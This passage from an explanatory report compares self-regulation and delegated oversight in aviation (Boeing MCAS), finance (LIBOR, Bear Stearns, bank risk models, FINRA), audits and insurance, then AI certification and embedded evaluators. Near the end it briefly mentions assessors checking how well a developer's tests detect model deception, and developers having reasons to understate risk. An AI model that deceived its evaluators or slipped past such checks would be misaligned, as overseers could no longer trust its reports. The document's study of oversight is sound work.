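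Boeing also wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the new one without simulator training. It had agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of each aircraft for Southwest Airlines if the FAA required such training. Across Southwest's orders and options, that discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Managers kept a countdown clock for the programme's deadlines in a conference room.

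The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single external sensor. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed to the plan.

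Boeing already had evidence that an MCAS malfunction could be deadly. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four representatives knew of this test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Within hours, FAA officials who did not know about the change let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

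In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A similar failure in March 2019 killed 157 people on an Ethiopian Airlines flight.

One of the representatives asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS, and in 2016 one warned colleagues that the system might activate repeatedly. They raised these concerns inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

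Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and others read the evidence differently. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had followed the rules, and an expert panel appointed by the transportation secretary defended the delegation system. The committee accepted that the representatives had broken no rule in some of the cases where they stayed silent, but if an aircraft model can meet every requirement and still crash twice in five months, the requirements are inadequate.

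Even the threat of an enormous loss does little to make a company careful if the people making the decisions do not know about the risk. The crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion by early 2020, almost 50 times the most it could have owed Southwest. But the chief project engineer who approved the more powerful MCAS told the committee he had not known that it used only one sensor or that a test pilot had struggled with it.

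### The 2020 law and the door plug

In October 2018, three weeks before the first crash, Congress told the FAA to "delegate fully" certain functions to approved companies. Notes to the U.S. Code show that Congress removed this duty in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The law also barred the FAA from delegating the approval of key safety features and required the agency to authorise each company representative directly, according to Travel Weekly's *Pilots praise beefed-up FAA aircraft certification*.

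Other provisions addressed the pressure on representatives. They gave representatives FAA advisers to consult and set fines for supervisors who interfere with their work, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*. Companies must also survey representatives anonymously every year, as Aviation Week's *New Protections In Place For FAA Designees* reports.

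These reforms dealt mainly with design, but Boeing's next serious failure happened in the factory. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet. All 177 people on board survived. Michigan Public (2025) reports that somebody at Boeing had put the panel back after repair work without the four bolts that held it in place, and that investigators never found out who. Any one of the bolts could have prevented the accident.

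Nobody recorded the work on the 737 Max 9 door plug that later blew out, so no inspector knew to check it, according to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*. Boeing had a voluntary safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and reducing risks. According to ConsumerAffairs' *NTSB finds Boeing failures caused door plug blowout on 737 Max 9*, the NTSB found the system inadequate and noted that the FAA did not formally oversee it. A 2020 law called for such systems to become compulsory, but the FAA did not issue its rule until April 2024.

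The FAA has since returned some authority to Boeing. It had taken back the issuing of final safety certificates for each new MAX after the 2019 crash, and for each new 787, a larger aircraft, in 2022. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's general authorisation for three years. From September 2025 it let Boeing issue final certificates for some of these aircraft again, with company employees and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. Delegation therefore continues in 2026, but the FAA checks more of the work itself.

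### Why reporting has held up better than delegation

A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA gains protection and costs the airline little, whereas a Boeing representative who reported a problem with MCAS could have delayed the aircraft and cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars. Silence also matters more when the FAA delegates oversight to a manufacturer's employees. NASA can spot a confusing airport approach even if only one pilot in ten reports it, but the FAA may never hear of a dangerous test if the few engineers who know about it say nothing.

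The reporting programmes also give the FAA information it would not otherwise have, and it still has its inspectors if reporting works badly. Delegation replaces the FAA's own checks, so if it works badly, there may be no one else checking.

Failures of reporting are harder to see, though, because nobody can count unfiled reports. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS had malfunctioned on the same aircraft. A third pilot in the cockpit helped the crew stop it by cutting power to part of the controls. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but not this remedy, and the next crew did not know about it. Reports also help only if somebody acts on them. American pilots complained to ASRS about the MAX in November 2018, and one harshly criticised its manual, but the FAA grounded the aircraft only after the second crash.

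AI developers have some of the same reasons to share reports. They see many small failures, their engineers often learn of them first, and similar training methods can produce similar faults at different companies. But a copy of ASRS for AI would lack one of the original's main incentives, since pilots report partly because the FAA can waive a penalty. An AI engineer whose mistake breaks no law gains nothing from a regulator's promise not to punish it, and may worry more about being fired or exposing the company to a lawsuit. An AI scheme would need to protect people from those consequences, as ASAP does with company discipline.

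Anonymity would also be more difficult. NASA can describe an incident without revealing which of many airlines was involved, but so few companies develop frontier AI that the details of a failure might easily identify one of them. Logs of what AI agents do are roughly equivalent to FOQA data, but they can contain customers' secrets, and companies may not want rivals to learn how their systems work. Laws that require developers to report serious incidents do not depend on volunteers, but they do not cover most of the near misses that ASRS was set up to collect.

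## What happened when financial firms supervised themselves?

Before 2008, the largest American investment banks could choose whether anyone supervised their business as a whole, whereas an aircraft maker cannot opt out of FAA oversight. Elsewhere in finance, banks supplied the figures behind a major interest rate, rating agencies collected fees from the companies they rated, and big lenders estimated how risky their own loans were. Safety in finance mostly means that a firm does not cheat people or collapse. A collapse can hurt many third parties, because other firms may fail with it and taxpayers may have to pay for a rescue.

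### Five investment banks volunteer

In the early 2000s the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated the investment banks' brokerage subsidiaries, but no law required the parent companies to measure capital for the whole group, as SEC chairman Christopher Cox pointed out in 2008. Capital is what a firm owns minus what it owes, so it is how much the firm can lose before it cannot repay its lenders.

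In 2004 the SEC offered to let a bank's brokerage arm use mathematical models, instead of the SEC's standard rule, to calculate how much capital it needed, provided the parent company agreed to supervision of the whole group. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all accepted. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), they did so because the new method treated their capital more favourably and because the European Union was going to restrict the European business of American firms that had no group-wide supervisor at home.

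Members had to hold capital worth at least 10 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. A $100 asset with a 50 per cent risk weight counts as $50 in that total. They also had to keep enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a year without unsecured loans. Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five, met both requirements the whole time, according to its own figures.

In the week of 10 March 2008, rumours spread that Bear was running out of cash. Its lenders then refused to renew even loans backed by securities worth more than the amount borrowed. The programme's test had assumed that a firm could always borrow on those terms. Bear needed emergency money from the Federal Reserve on Friday, and by Sunday it had agreed to sell itself to JP Morgan.

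The inspector general found that the SEC's staff had seen many of the warning signs. They knew before Bear joined that its holdings of mortgage securities had been growing for years and exceeded the bank's own limits. They also knew that its risk managers were short-staffed, sometimes lacked expertise in mortgage securities, and worked so closely with the traders that their independence was in doubt. But they did not make Bear cut its mortgage holdings or its borrowing. The SEC had also admitted four of the five banks before it finished inspecting them.

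Before it collapsed, Bear Stearns had about $33 of assets for every $1 of capital, so a 3 per cent fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out its shareholders' stake. It could still pass the capital test because the test gave less weight to assets that looked safe. Assuming the test measured capital the same way as the 33-to-1 figure, Bear would have passed if the average risk weight of its assets was below about 30 per cent.

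The programme's fault was that it set no limit on the banks' total borrowing. Critics often say that it abolished a limit of 15 to 1, but that limit, from the older rule, applied to the brokerage subsidiary, and a broker could choose to meet a different test instead.

Cox closed the programme on 26 September 2008. "Voluntary regulation does not work", he said in the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), arguing that the banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the SEC's supervision. The inspector general's evidence partly supports him. SEC staff had acted as though they had no mandate to demand more capital from Bear while its capital ratio was above 10 per cent. But the inspector general found no sign that they had pressed Bear to raise capital before March 2008, so nobody knows whether it would have refused.

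By then the SEC had almost no investment banks left to supervise. JP Morgan had bought Bear Stearns, Lehman was bankrupt, Bank of America was buying Merrill Lynch, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were moving to compulsory supervision by the Federal Reserve.

### Compulsory supervision failed too

Cox's conclusion is too strong, because firms with compulsory supervisors also failed in 2008. Washington Mutual, whose collapse was the largest bank failure in American history, had a federal regulator with full legal powers. Citigroup did too, and it needed a government rescue.

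Bear's capital requirement came from the Basel standards, the international rules for banks. The SEC said in its defence that no regulatory model, including Basel and its own programme, had considered that secured loans might become completely unavailable. If so, a law making Bear follow the same rules would not have saved it. The inspector general also said that the audit had not shown that poor supervision caused the collapse.

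A law could have given the SEC the power to demand more than the minimum capital. Under the Basel standards, supervisors should expect banks to hold more than the minimum and should step in early. Cox asked Congress for the authority to set capital levels and to restrict a weak bank's business, which suggests that he thought the SEC lacked it. But supervisors also have to use such powers in time, and Washington Mutual's regulator acted too late. All five big independent investment banks joined the voluntary programme, so, as with nuclear plants, there is no similar group of non-members to compare them with.

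### An interest rate that banks reported themselves

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was supposed to show what large banks paid to borrow from each other. *The LIBOR Scandal* (2013) explains that their trade association, the British Bankers' Association, ran it. Every working day, each bank on a panel submitted an estimate of its own borrowing cost, and LIBOR was the average of the middle half of these estimates.

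Contracts worth well over $300 trillion referred to LIBOR, according to the Wheatley Review (2012), the official British inquiry. On $300 trillion, a change of 0.01 percentage points in the rate for a year moves $30 billion from one side of the contracts to the other.

Dropping the extreme estimates limited how far one bank could move LIBOR, but it did not stop manipulation. Suppose 16 banks submit 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and so on up to 2.15 per cent. The middle eight run from 2.04 to 2.11, and their average is 2.075. If the bank at 2.11 submits 1.95 instead, the calculation drops its estimate, but the middle eight now run from 2.03 to 2.10 and LIBOR falls to 2.065. A trader at that bank who owes three months' interest at LIBOR on $10 billion saves $250,000.

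Banks had another reason to submit low figures during the financial crisis. The association published each bank's estimate, so a bank that admitted paying more than the others looked as if it was in trouble. Outsiders could not easily check the estimates, because banks were making few such loans to each other and the submissions depended largely on judgement. In terms of the promise-keeping model, banks had much to gain from cheating and little chance of being caught.

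Newspapers questioned the figures in 2008, but the association stayed in charge. Investigators later found messages in which traders had asked the colleagues who submitted the figures to make them higher or lower. In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay British and American authorities about £290 million. The Independent reported that the chancellor of the exchequer then asked Martin Wheatley, a senior financial regulator, to review LIBOR.

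Wheatley recommended keeping LIBOR but replacing the British Bankers' Association with an independent administrator, according to Clifford Chance's *The Wheatley Review on LIBOR* (2012). The review also said banks should back their submissions with evidence of actual transactions, Out-Law reported. In *Independent review into LIBOR published*, Treasury minister Greg Clark said that "the self-regulation of LIBOR has failed".

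Mondaq's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* notes that one of Wheatley's proposals reduced transparency by withholding each bank's submission for three months, so that banks would have less reason to submit a flattering number. Publishing a safety figure puts pressure on a firm to improve it, but if the firm produces the figure itself and nobody can check it, the firm can respond by lying.

Despite the reforms, regulators eventually moved markets from LIBOR to other rates because banks lent each other too little for the submissions to be based on real transactions. The panel banks for US dollar LIBOR made their last submissions in June 2023. Its main replacement is calculated from records of actual overnight loans.

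### Ratings paid for by the company rated

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. A company that issues a bond pays a rating agency for its rating, and investors use the rating for free. The company wants a high grade because it makes borrowing cheaper. The agencies argue that their reputation keeps them honest, since they would have nothing to sell if investors stopped believing them.

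If that is true, competition could help or hurt, because a new agency gives investors another opinion but also gives companies somewhere else to take their business. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this using the growth of Fitch, a small agency that expanded to challenge Moody's and Standard & Poor's. In the median industry, Fitch issued less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others, so the researchers could compare them.

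Where Fitch gained more business, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting bond prices and defaults. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

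Financial ratios from company accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as in others. This counts against the explanation that Fitch grew fastest where default was already hard to predict. The result also held when Becker and Milbourn replaced Fitch's actual share with one predicted from its position in 1995.

Klein and Leffler's theory offers an explanation, since a rival reduces the future profits that give an agency a reason to stay honest. In the promise-keeping model with a discount factor of 0.9 and a one in ten chance of detection, cutting the trusted firm's profit from 10 to 6 lowers the largest saving it will give up to keep its promise from 9 to 5.4. Rating agencies may be especially vulnerable to this because defaults are rare and can come years after a rating, so investors are slow to notice bad ratings. Moody's revenue grew from $457 million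 in 1997 to $2.26 billion in 2007 despite competition from Fitch, but the theory requires only that its future profits were smaller than they would have been without Fitch, which is difficult to observe.

The finding is also disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used the same measure of competition and found no evidence that competition inflated ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries. Neither study covers mortgage securities, where the agencies made their most damaging mistakes before 2008. Competition therefore does not seem to have reliably improved ratings, and it may have made them worse.

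### Banks that measured their own risk

The law requires ordinary banks to hold capital, but the Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, gave them some choice about how to calculate how much. Under the standard method, an unsecured loan to a company normally had a risk weight of 100 per cent, however safe the company was. Under the other method, the bank used its own models, which supervisors had to approve first, to estimate the company's chance of defaulting within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed.

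*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied the 45 German banks that adopted the models. These banks moved their loans to the new method in stages, so for several years their estimates of default risk affected their capital for some loans but not for others. Often two banks had lent to the same company and both estimated its chance of default, but only one of them gained from a low estimate.

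That bank's estimate of the chance of default was 22 to 29 per cent lower on average. If the other bank's estimate was 0.38 per cent, the median in the data, the bank that gained would put it at about 0.27 to 0.30 per cent. The lower estimate reduced the capital it needed for the loan by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent.

Across all the loans under the new method, companies defaulted more often than the banks had estimated. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital these loans required by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent. The banks underestimated defaults every year until the data ended in 2012, including during Germany's recovery, so the crisis alone does not explain the shortfall. The banks also charged at least as much interest on these loans as on the others, so they seem to have known that the loans were no safer.

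Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. Banks did not lower their estimates for existing loans when those loans moved to the new method. The bias was worse for loans made after the reform, perhaps because staff had less reason to record bad news about a borrower. It was also worse at banks that were short of capital. Supervisors had checked the models, but some banks had more than 100, with thousands of parameters, and supervisors could not easily tell an optimistic assumption from an honest mistake.

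*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found similar behaviour in trading. A large bank reports a daily loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100, or about 0.63 times a quarter. In 497 quarterly reports, large American, European and Canadian banks exceeded it an average of 0.54 times, close to the expected rate. But the average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, so the banks' figures were least reliable during the crisis.

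Sudden market falls could explain much of that rise. To separate their effect from that of deliberate under-reporting, Begley and colleagues compared banks in the same quarter and each bank with itself over time. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, a fairly large drop, its losses exceeded its reported figure an average of 1.17 more times in the next quarter. Raising money is expensive for a bank in that position, so it gains most from reporting a low risk now, even if it may pay a penalty later.

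The penalty may have encouraged some of this. Regulators left a bank alone if it exceeded its figure no more than four times in a year. A fifth breach brought closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. Banks just past that threshold exceeded their figures almost five times as often in the next quarter as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues think that a bank past the threshold had already incurred much of the penalty for getting caught, and so had less to lose from further breaches. Worse models are unlikely to explain the difference, since a bank's models probably don't deteriorate much between the fourth breach and the fifth, but the banks on either side of the threshold may have differed in other ways.

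A frontier safety framework gives an AI developer a similar incentive to underestimate risk, because the developer's own tests help determine which safeguards its model needs. AI has no data comparable to those on the German loans, where one bank gained from a low risk estimate and another did not. If AI developers behave like banks, their tests will be least reliable when the developers are short of money or behind a rival.

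A later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025), favours simpler rules, such as a limit on total borrowing relative to capital. Such a limit leaves much less room for judgement, and Bear Stearns would have exceeded it. But it treats safe and risky loans alike, so a bank can seek higher returns by making riskier loans without holding more capital. Regulators adopted risk models partly to solve this problem.

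### A self-regulator with legal powers

Nearly every American broker that deals with the public must by law belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which has much stronger powers than the trade association behind LIBOR. FINRA inspects its members and enforces both its own rules and federal securities law, as its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* describes. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and inspects some brokers itself.

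A broker that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public, whereas a chemical company that left Responsible Care could keep making chemicals. For example, FINRA expelled the brokerage Reid & Rudiger for trading excessively in customers' accounts and barred the firm's two founders from working for any member firm, according to FINRA's *News Releases & Statements*.

FINRA filed 730 disciplinary actions in 2024 and expelled four firms, according to its *Key Statistics*. It ordered members to pay $75.6 million in fines and surrendered profits, and another $24 million to customers. In 2025 total fines rose, but the number of fines of $1 million or more fell from 15 to 10 and payments to customers fell by about a third, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*. These figures cannot show whether FINRA is doing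 well, since a fall could mean better behaviour or weaker enforcement. But the fines are small for the size of the industry. The fines and surrendered profits ordered in 2024 come to about $120 for each of the almost 640,000 registered representatives that FINRA (2026) reports for 2025.

Records of individual advisers are better evidence. FINRA makes advisers disclose customer complaints and disciplinary cases, and publishes the records on a free website, BrokerCheck. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used these records to study the whole industry and found that 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct, rising to more than 15 per cent at some of the largest firms. About a third of the advisers with a record of misconduct were repeat offenders.

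*The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct* (Matvos and Seru 2019) reports that about 48 per cent of advisers leave their firm within a year of misconduct, compared with 19 per cent of other advisers, so most firms do seem to care about it. But about half of those who lose their jobs find another in the industry within a year, and roughly three quarters of all advisers who commit misconduct are still working in the industry a year later. Those who change firms tend to move to ones that employ more people with similar records and punish misconduct less.

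Advisers with a record of misconduct are five times as likely to commit misconduct as otherwise similar advisers in the same firm and place. Customers could avoid much of the harm by checking advisers' records on BrokerCheck, but many do not know that the records exist or how to read them. Misconduct is 19 per cent more common in counties with below-average incomes and education. British investors punished financial firms that had cheated customers, but those firms' fines were announced, which made them much easier to notice than a database entry.

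The records do not prove that FINRA does little good. Some advisers or their firms may have settled complaints without doing anything wrong, and nobody knows how much misconduct there would be without FINRA. Government oversight is not obviously better. SEC examiners missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, as did FINRA, to which his brokerage belonged at the time.

Still, most advisers with a recent record of misconduct keep working in the industry, even though FINRA has the power to bar people from it. That is a serious weakness in a body that some people want to copy for AI. After Egan and colleagues first circulated their results, FINRA made the hiring of advisers with bad records an inspection priority. Since 2022 it has also been able to require firms with unusually bad records to set aside money they cannot withdraw without its permission.

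## Can auditors, insurers and buyers enforce a voluntary standard?

FINRA can discipline brokers because the law makes them join, but companies can also make a voluntary standard very hard for other companies to refuse. For example, no American law requires a toaster manufacturer to send its toasters to a safety laboratory, but a manufacturer that doesn't will struggle to get them into large shops.

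A buyer can enforce a voluntary standard by writing it into its contracts with suppliers, much as Ford and General Motors did with ISO 14001. If a supplier ignores the standard, the buyer can cancel the order or sue. An insurer can refuse to cover a firm that ignores the standard, and a firm without insurance may be unable to borrow money or rent a building.

After an accident, a published standard can also help a court decide whether a firm took reasonable care. But following common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held a tug owner liable for coal barges that sank in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. Few tug companies supplied them at the time, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

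The body that writes a standard can be liable too. In 1996 New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the American Association of Blood Banks owed a duty of care to a patient who had caught HIV from a transfusion. The association had not recommended a screening test that might have kept the infected blood out. Rulings like this discourage lax standards, but they may also deter some associations from writing standards at all.

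### Insurers who inspected boilers

Steam boiler explosions killed many people in the nineteenth century, including more than 1,000 on the steamboat Sultana, whose boilers exploded on the Mississippi in 1865. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened the next year. It had an engineer inspect each boiler before insuring it and at intervals afterward, and it refused to cover boilers it thought dangerous.

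An insurer will pay for inspections if they reduce claims by more than they cost. Suppose a boiler has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding each year and an explosion does $20,000 of damage. If inspections costing $5 a year halve that chance, they save the insurer an average of $10 a year in claims. If the policy pays out no more than $5,000, they save only $2.50, and the insurer has no reason to pay for them.

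Inspectors also could not find every fault. In 1905 a boiler with a hidden crack in a seam exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state responded with rules for building boilers. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code in 1915, and most states eventually wrote it into law.

Fire insurers had similar worries about electricity. In 1894, they paid for the engineer William Merrill to found what became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), to find out which electrical products started fires. Manufacturers later took over paying for the tests, which gave UL the same conflict of interest as a rating agency paid by the companies it rates. UL seems to have stayed fairly honest, probably because insurers and city inspectors relied on its mark and would have stopped if approved products had kept catching fire. For decades, manufacturers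 also had no serious rival laboratory to turn to. UL inspectors visit factories unannounced to check that the goods still match the sample that passed.

### Who should pay the auditor?

Auditors don't pay for accidents they fail to prevent. In August 2012 an Italian company certified that the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi met a labour standard that covered health and safety. A few weeks later a fire there killed more than 250 people.

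The best evidence on how third-party audits go wrong comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Since 1996, Gujarat's more polluting factories have had to get an outside audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditor sent its readings to the state regulator, which could close the plant.

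The researchers left about half of the 473 plants under this system and changed several things at once for the rest. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from local universities repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

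Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of readings for particulates (dust and soot) broke the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. The false readings tended to sit just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same period reported more honestly under the new one, so differences in honesty between auditors do not fully explain the improvement.

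The plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, presumably because they had the most to lose from an accurate report.

Because the researchers changed everything at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund, the random assignment or the back-checks. The audits were also compulsory and backed by a regulator. A voluntary scheme could copy all the new rules for auditors and still achieve little if nobody acted on the reports. More inspection doesn't always help much either. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, found that doubling the rate of government inspections at some Gujarat plants raised compliance only slightly.

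Evidence from voluntary codes supports the audit experiment's findings, though it is weaker. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits by one company of whether factories followed their customers' codes of conduct. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, and when someone on the audit team had visited the factory before. Less experienced and less trained teams also reported fewer violations, as did all-male teams.

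Nobody repeated these audits, so some of the factories with fewer reported violations may actually have had fewer. Buyers may, for example, be more willing to pay for an audit where they already suspect a problem. But the result on payment fits the Gujarat experiment, and the result on repeat visits suggests that getting to know the people at a factory can make an auditor more lenient, even without a bribe.

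### After Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Two of the factories inside had been audited under a European buyers' code, which did not cover the building's structure.

Clothing brands responded with two schemes. More than 200 companies, mostly European, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with international trade unions. The Accord covered about 1,600 factories, and the unions could take a brand to binding arbitration for breaking its promises. Walmart, Gap and other mainly North American companies set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which covered several hundred factories. Unions had no comparable right to enforce the Alliance's promises.

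When the Alliance closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93 per cent of the required repairs. The Accord's figure at about that time was around 90 per cent. These similar rates do not by themselves show that making the Accord binding on brands was unnecessary.

But the comparison is poor. Many factories supplied members of both schemes, so an Accord inspection could lead to a repair that the Alliance also counted. Each scheme calculated its own figure, and the Alliance left out the factories it had suspended, which were likely to be the worst. The Alliance might also have been less demanding without competition from the Accord.

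Both schemes threatened factories that refused repairs with the loss of every member's business. That shared threat may explain the similar repair rates better than the legal status of the brands' own promises does. Factories that supplied neither group came under a government programme and made much slower progress, though they were often smaller and had less money.

The Accord's binding terms mattered when a brand fell behind. The unions brought two arbitration cases under them, and in January 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs. After the first agreement expired, the Accord's members signed new binding ones.

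Pressure from the Alliance's brands still increased factories' compliance with a Bangladeshi law on safety committees and slightly improved some measures of safety. Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, worked with the brands on an experiment in 84 factories, in which the brands pressed a random half to obey the law.

### A certificate for AI

AI companies can now also get certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023 that describes a management system for AI. A firm has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, set objectives, give someone responsibility for them, and review the results. An outside certifier checks that the management system exists and that the firm uses it. Anthropic received its certificate in January 2025.

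The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework groups risk management under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST does not issue certificates for it, and the framework lets each organisation decide what to measure and how much risk to accept.

Both are therefore management standards, and neither sets a required level of safety. A developer could comply fully and still release a model that helps people make weapons, if it had identified the risk and followed its own procedure for accepting it. Management standards can still be useful. Certification to a safety management standard seems to have reduced injuries at American workplaces, although certification under Responsible Care had no clear effect on pollution or accidents. Managers at those workplaces could count injuries and see whether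 a new procedure had worked, an advantage that AI developers lack.

A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a firm a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's guidance for generative AI or a similar framework. Firms therefore have a reason to adopt such a framework, and perhaps to look for their own violations.

### What insurers and large customers ask for

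Some insurers have responded to AI by excluding its risks from their cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove claims involving generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion puts some pressure on a business that uses AI, because the business must bear the loss itself and may ask the developer to share it, but it also removes the insurer's reason to inspect the risk.

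Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re, which now owns the Hartford boiler company, has sold policies that pay out if an AI system performs worse than its maker promised. The insurer has to test the system to price such a policy. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025, has written its own standard for AI agents and combines audits against it with insurance. This arrangement resembles boiler inspection much more than ISO certification does.

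Insurance works best for failures that are common and not too expensive, such as a customer service agent that promises refunds it shouldn't. Insurers have little data on disasters and limit how much they will pay. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the real figure was much lower. The month before, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. Insurers that limit cover to around $300 million have little extra reason to prevent a much larger disaster.

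Large customers mostly ask for safeguards that protect their own interests, since they have less reason to pay for protecting third parties. They commonly want information security certificates, and Microsoft has started to require ISO/IEC 42001 from some suppliers of AI systems.

A buyer can also use its power to weaken a safeguard. In early 2026 the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop contract terms that barred using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department labelled it a supply-chain risk, which could drive away other customers.

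### Assessors inside AI companies

Certificates and customers reveal little about how a developer trains its models, so some developers have begun to let outsiders observe their work from inside. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The six METR staff have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto what the team publishes.

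That improves on METR's earlier terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed an internal document for METR under those terms, which gave Anthropic the right to block the whole review. Anthropic didn't use that right and made no redactions.

Anthropic redacted parts of METR's first major assessment from inside the company. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, because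 it said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence that were missing, so readers know roughly how much they have to take on trust.

Anthropic has a different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic pays for the work directly. It has said pooled or government money would be better but neither exists yet, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR and more limited rights to publish.

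In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November), OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a narrower job than METR has at Anthropic, and OpenAI can request redactions and delays.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of a six-week assessment in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI provides computing and office space. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on any request for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap because a developer's most capable models are often unreleased.

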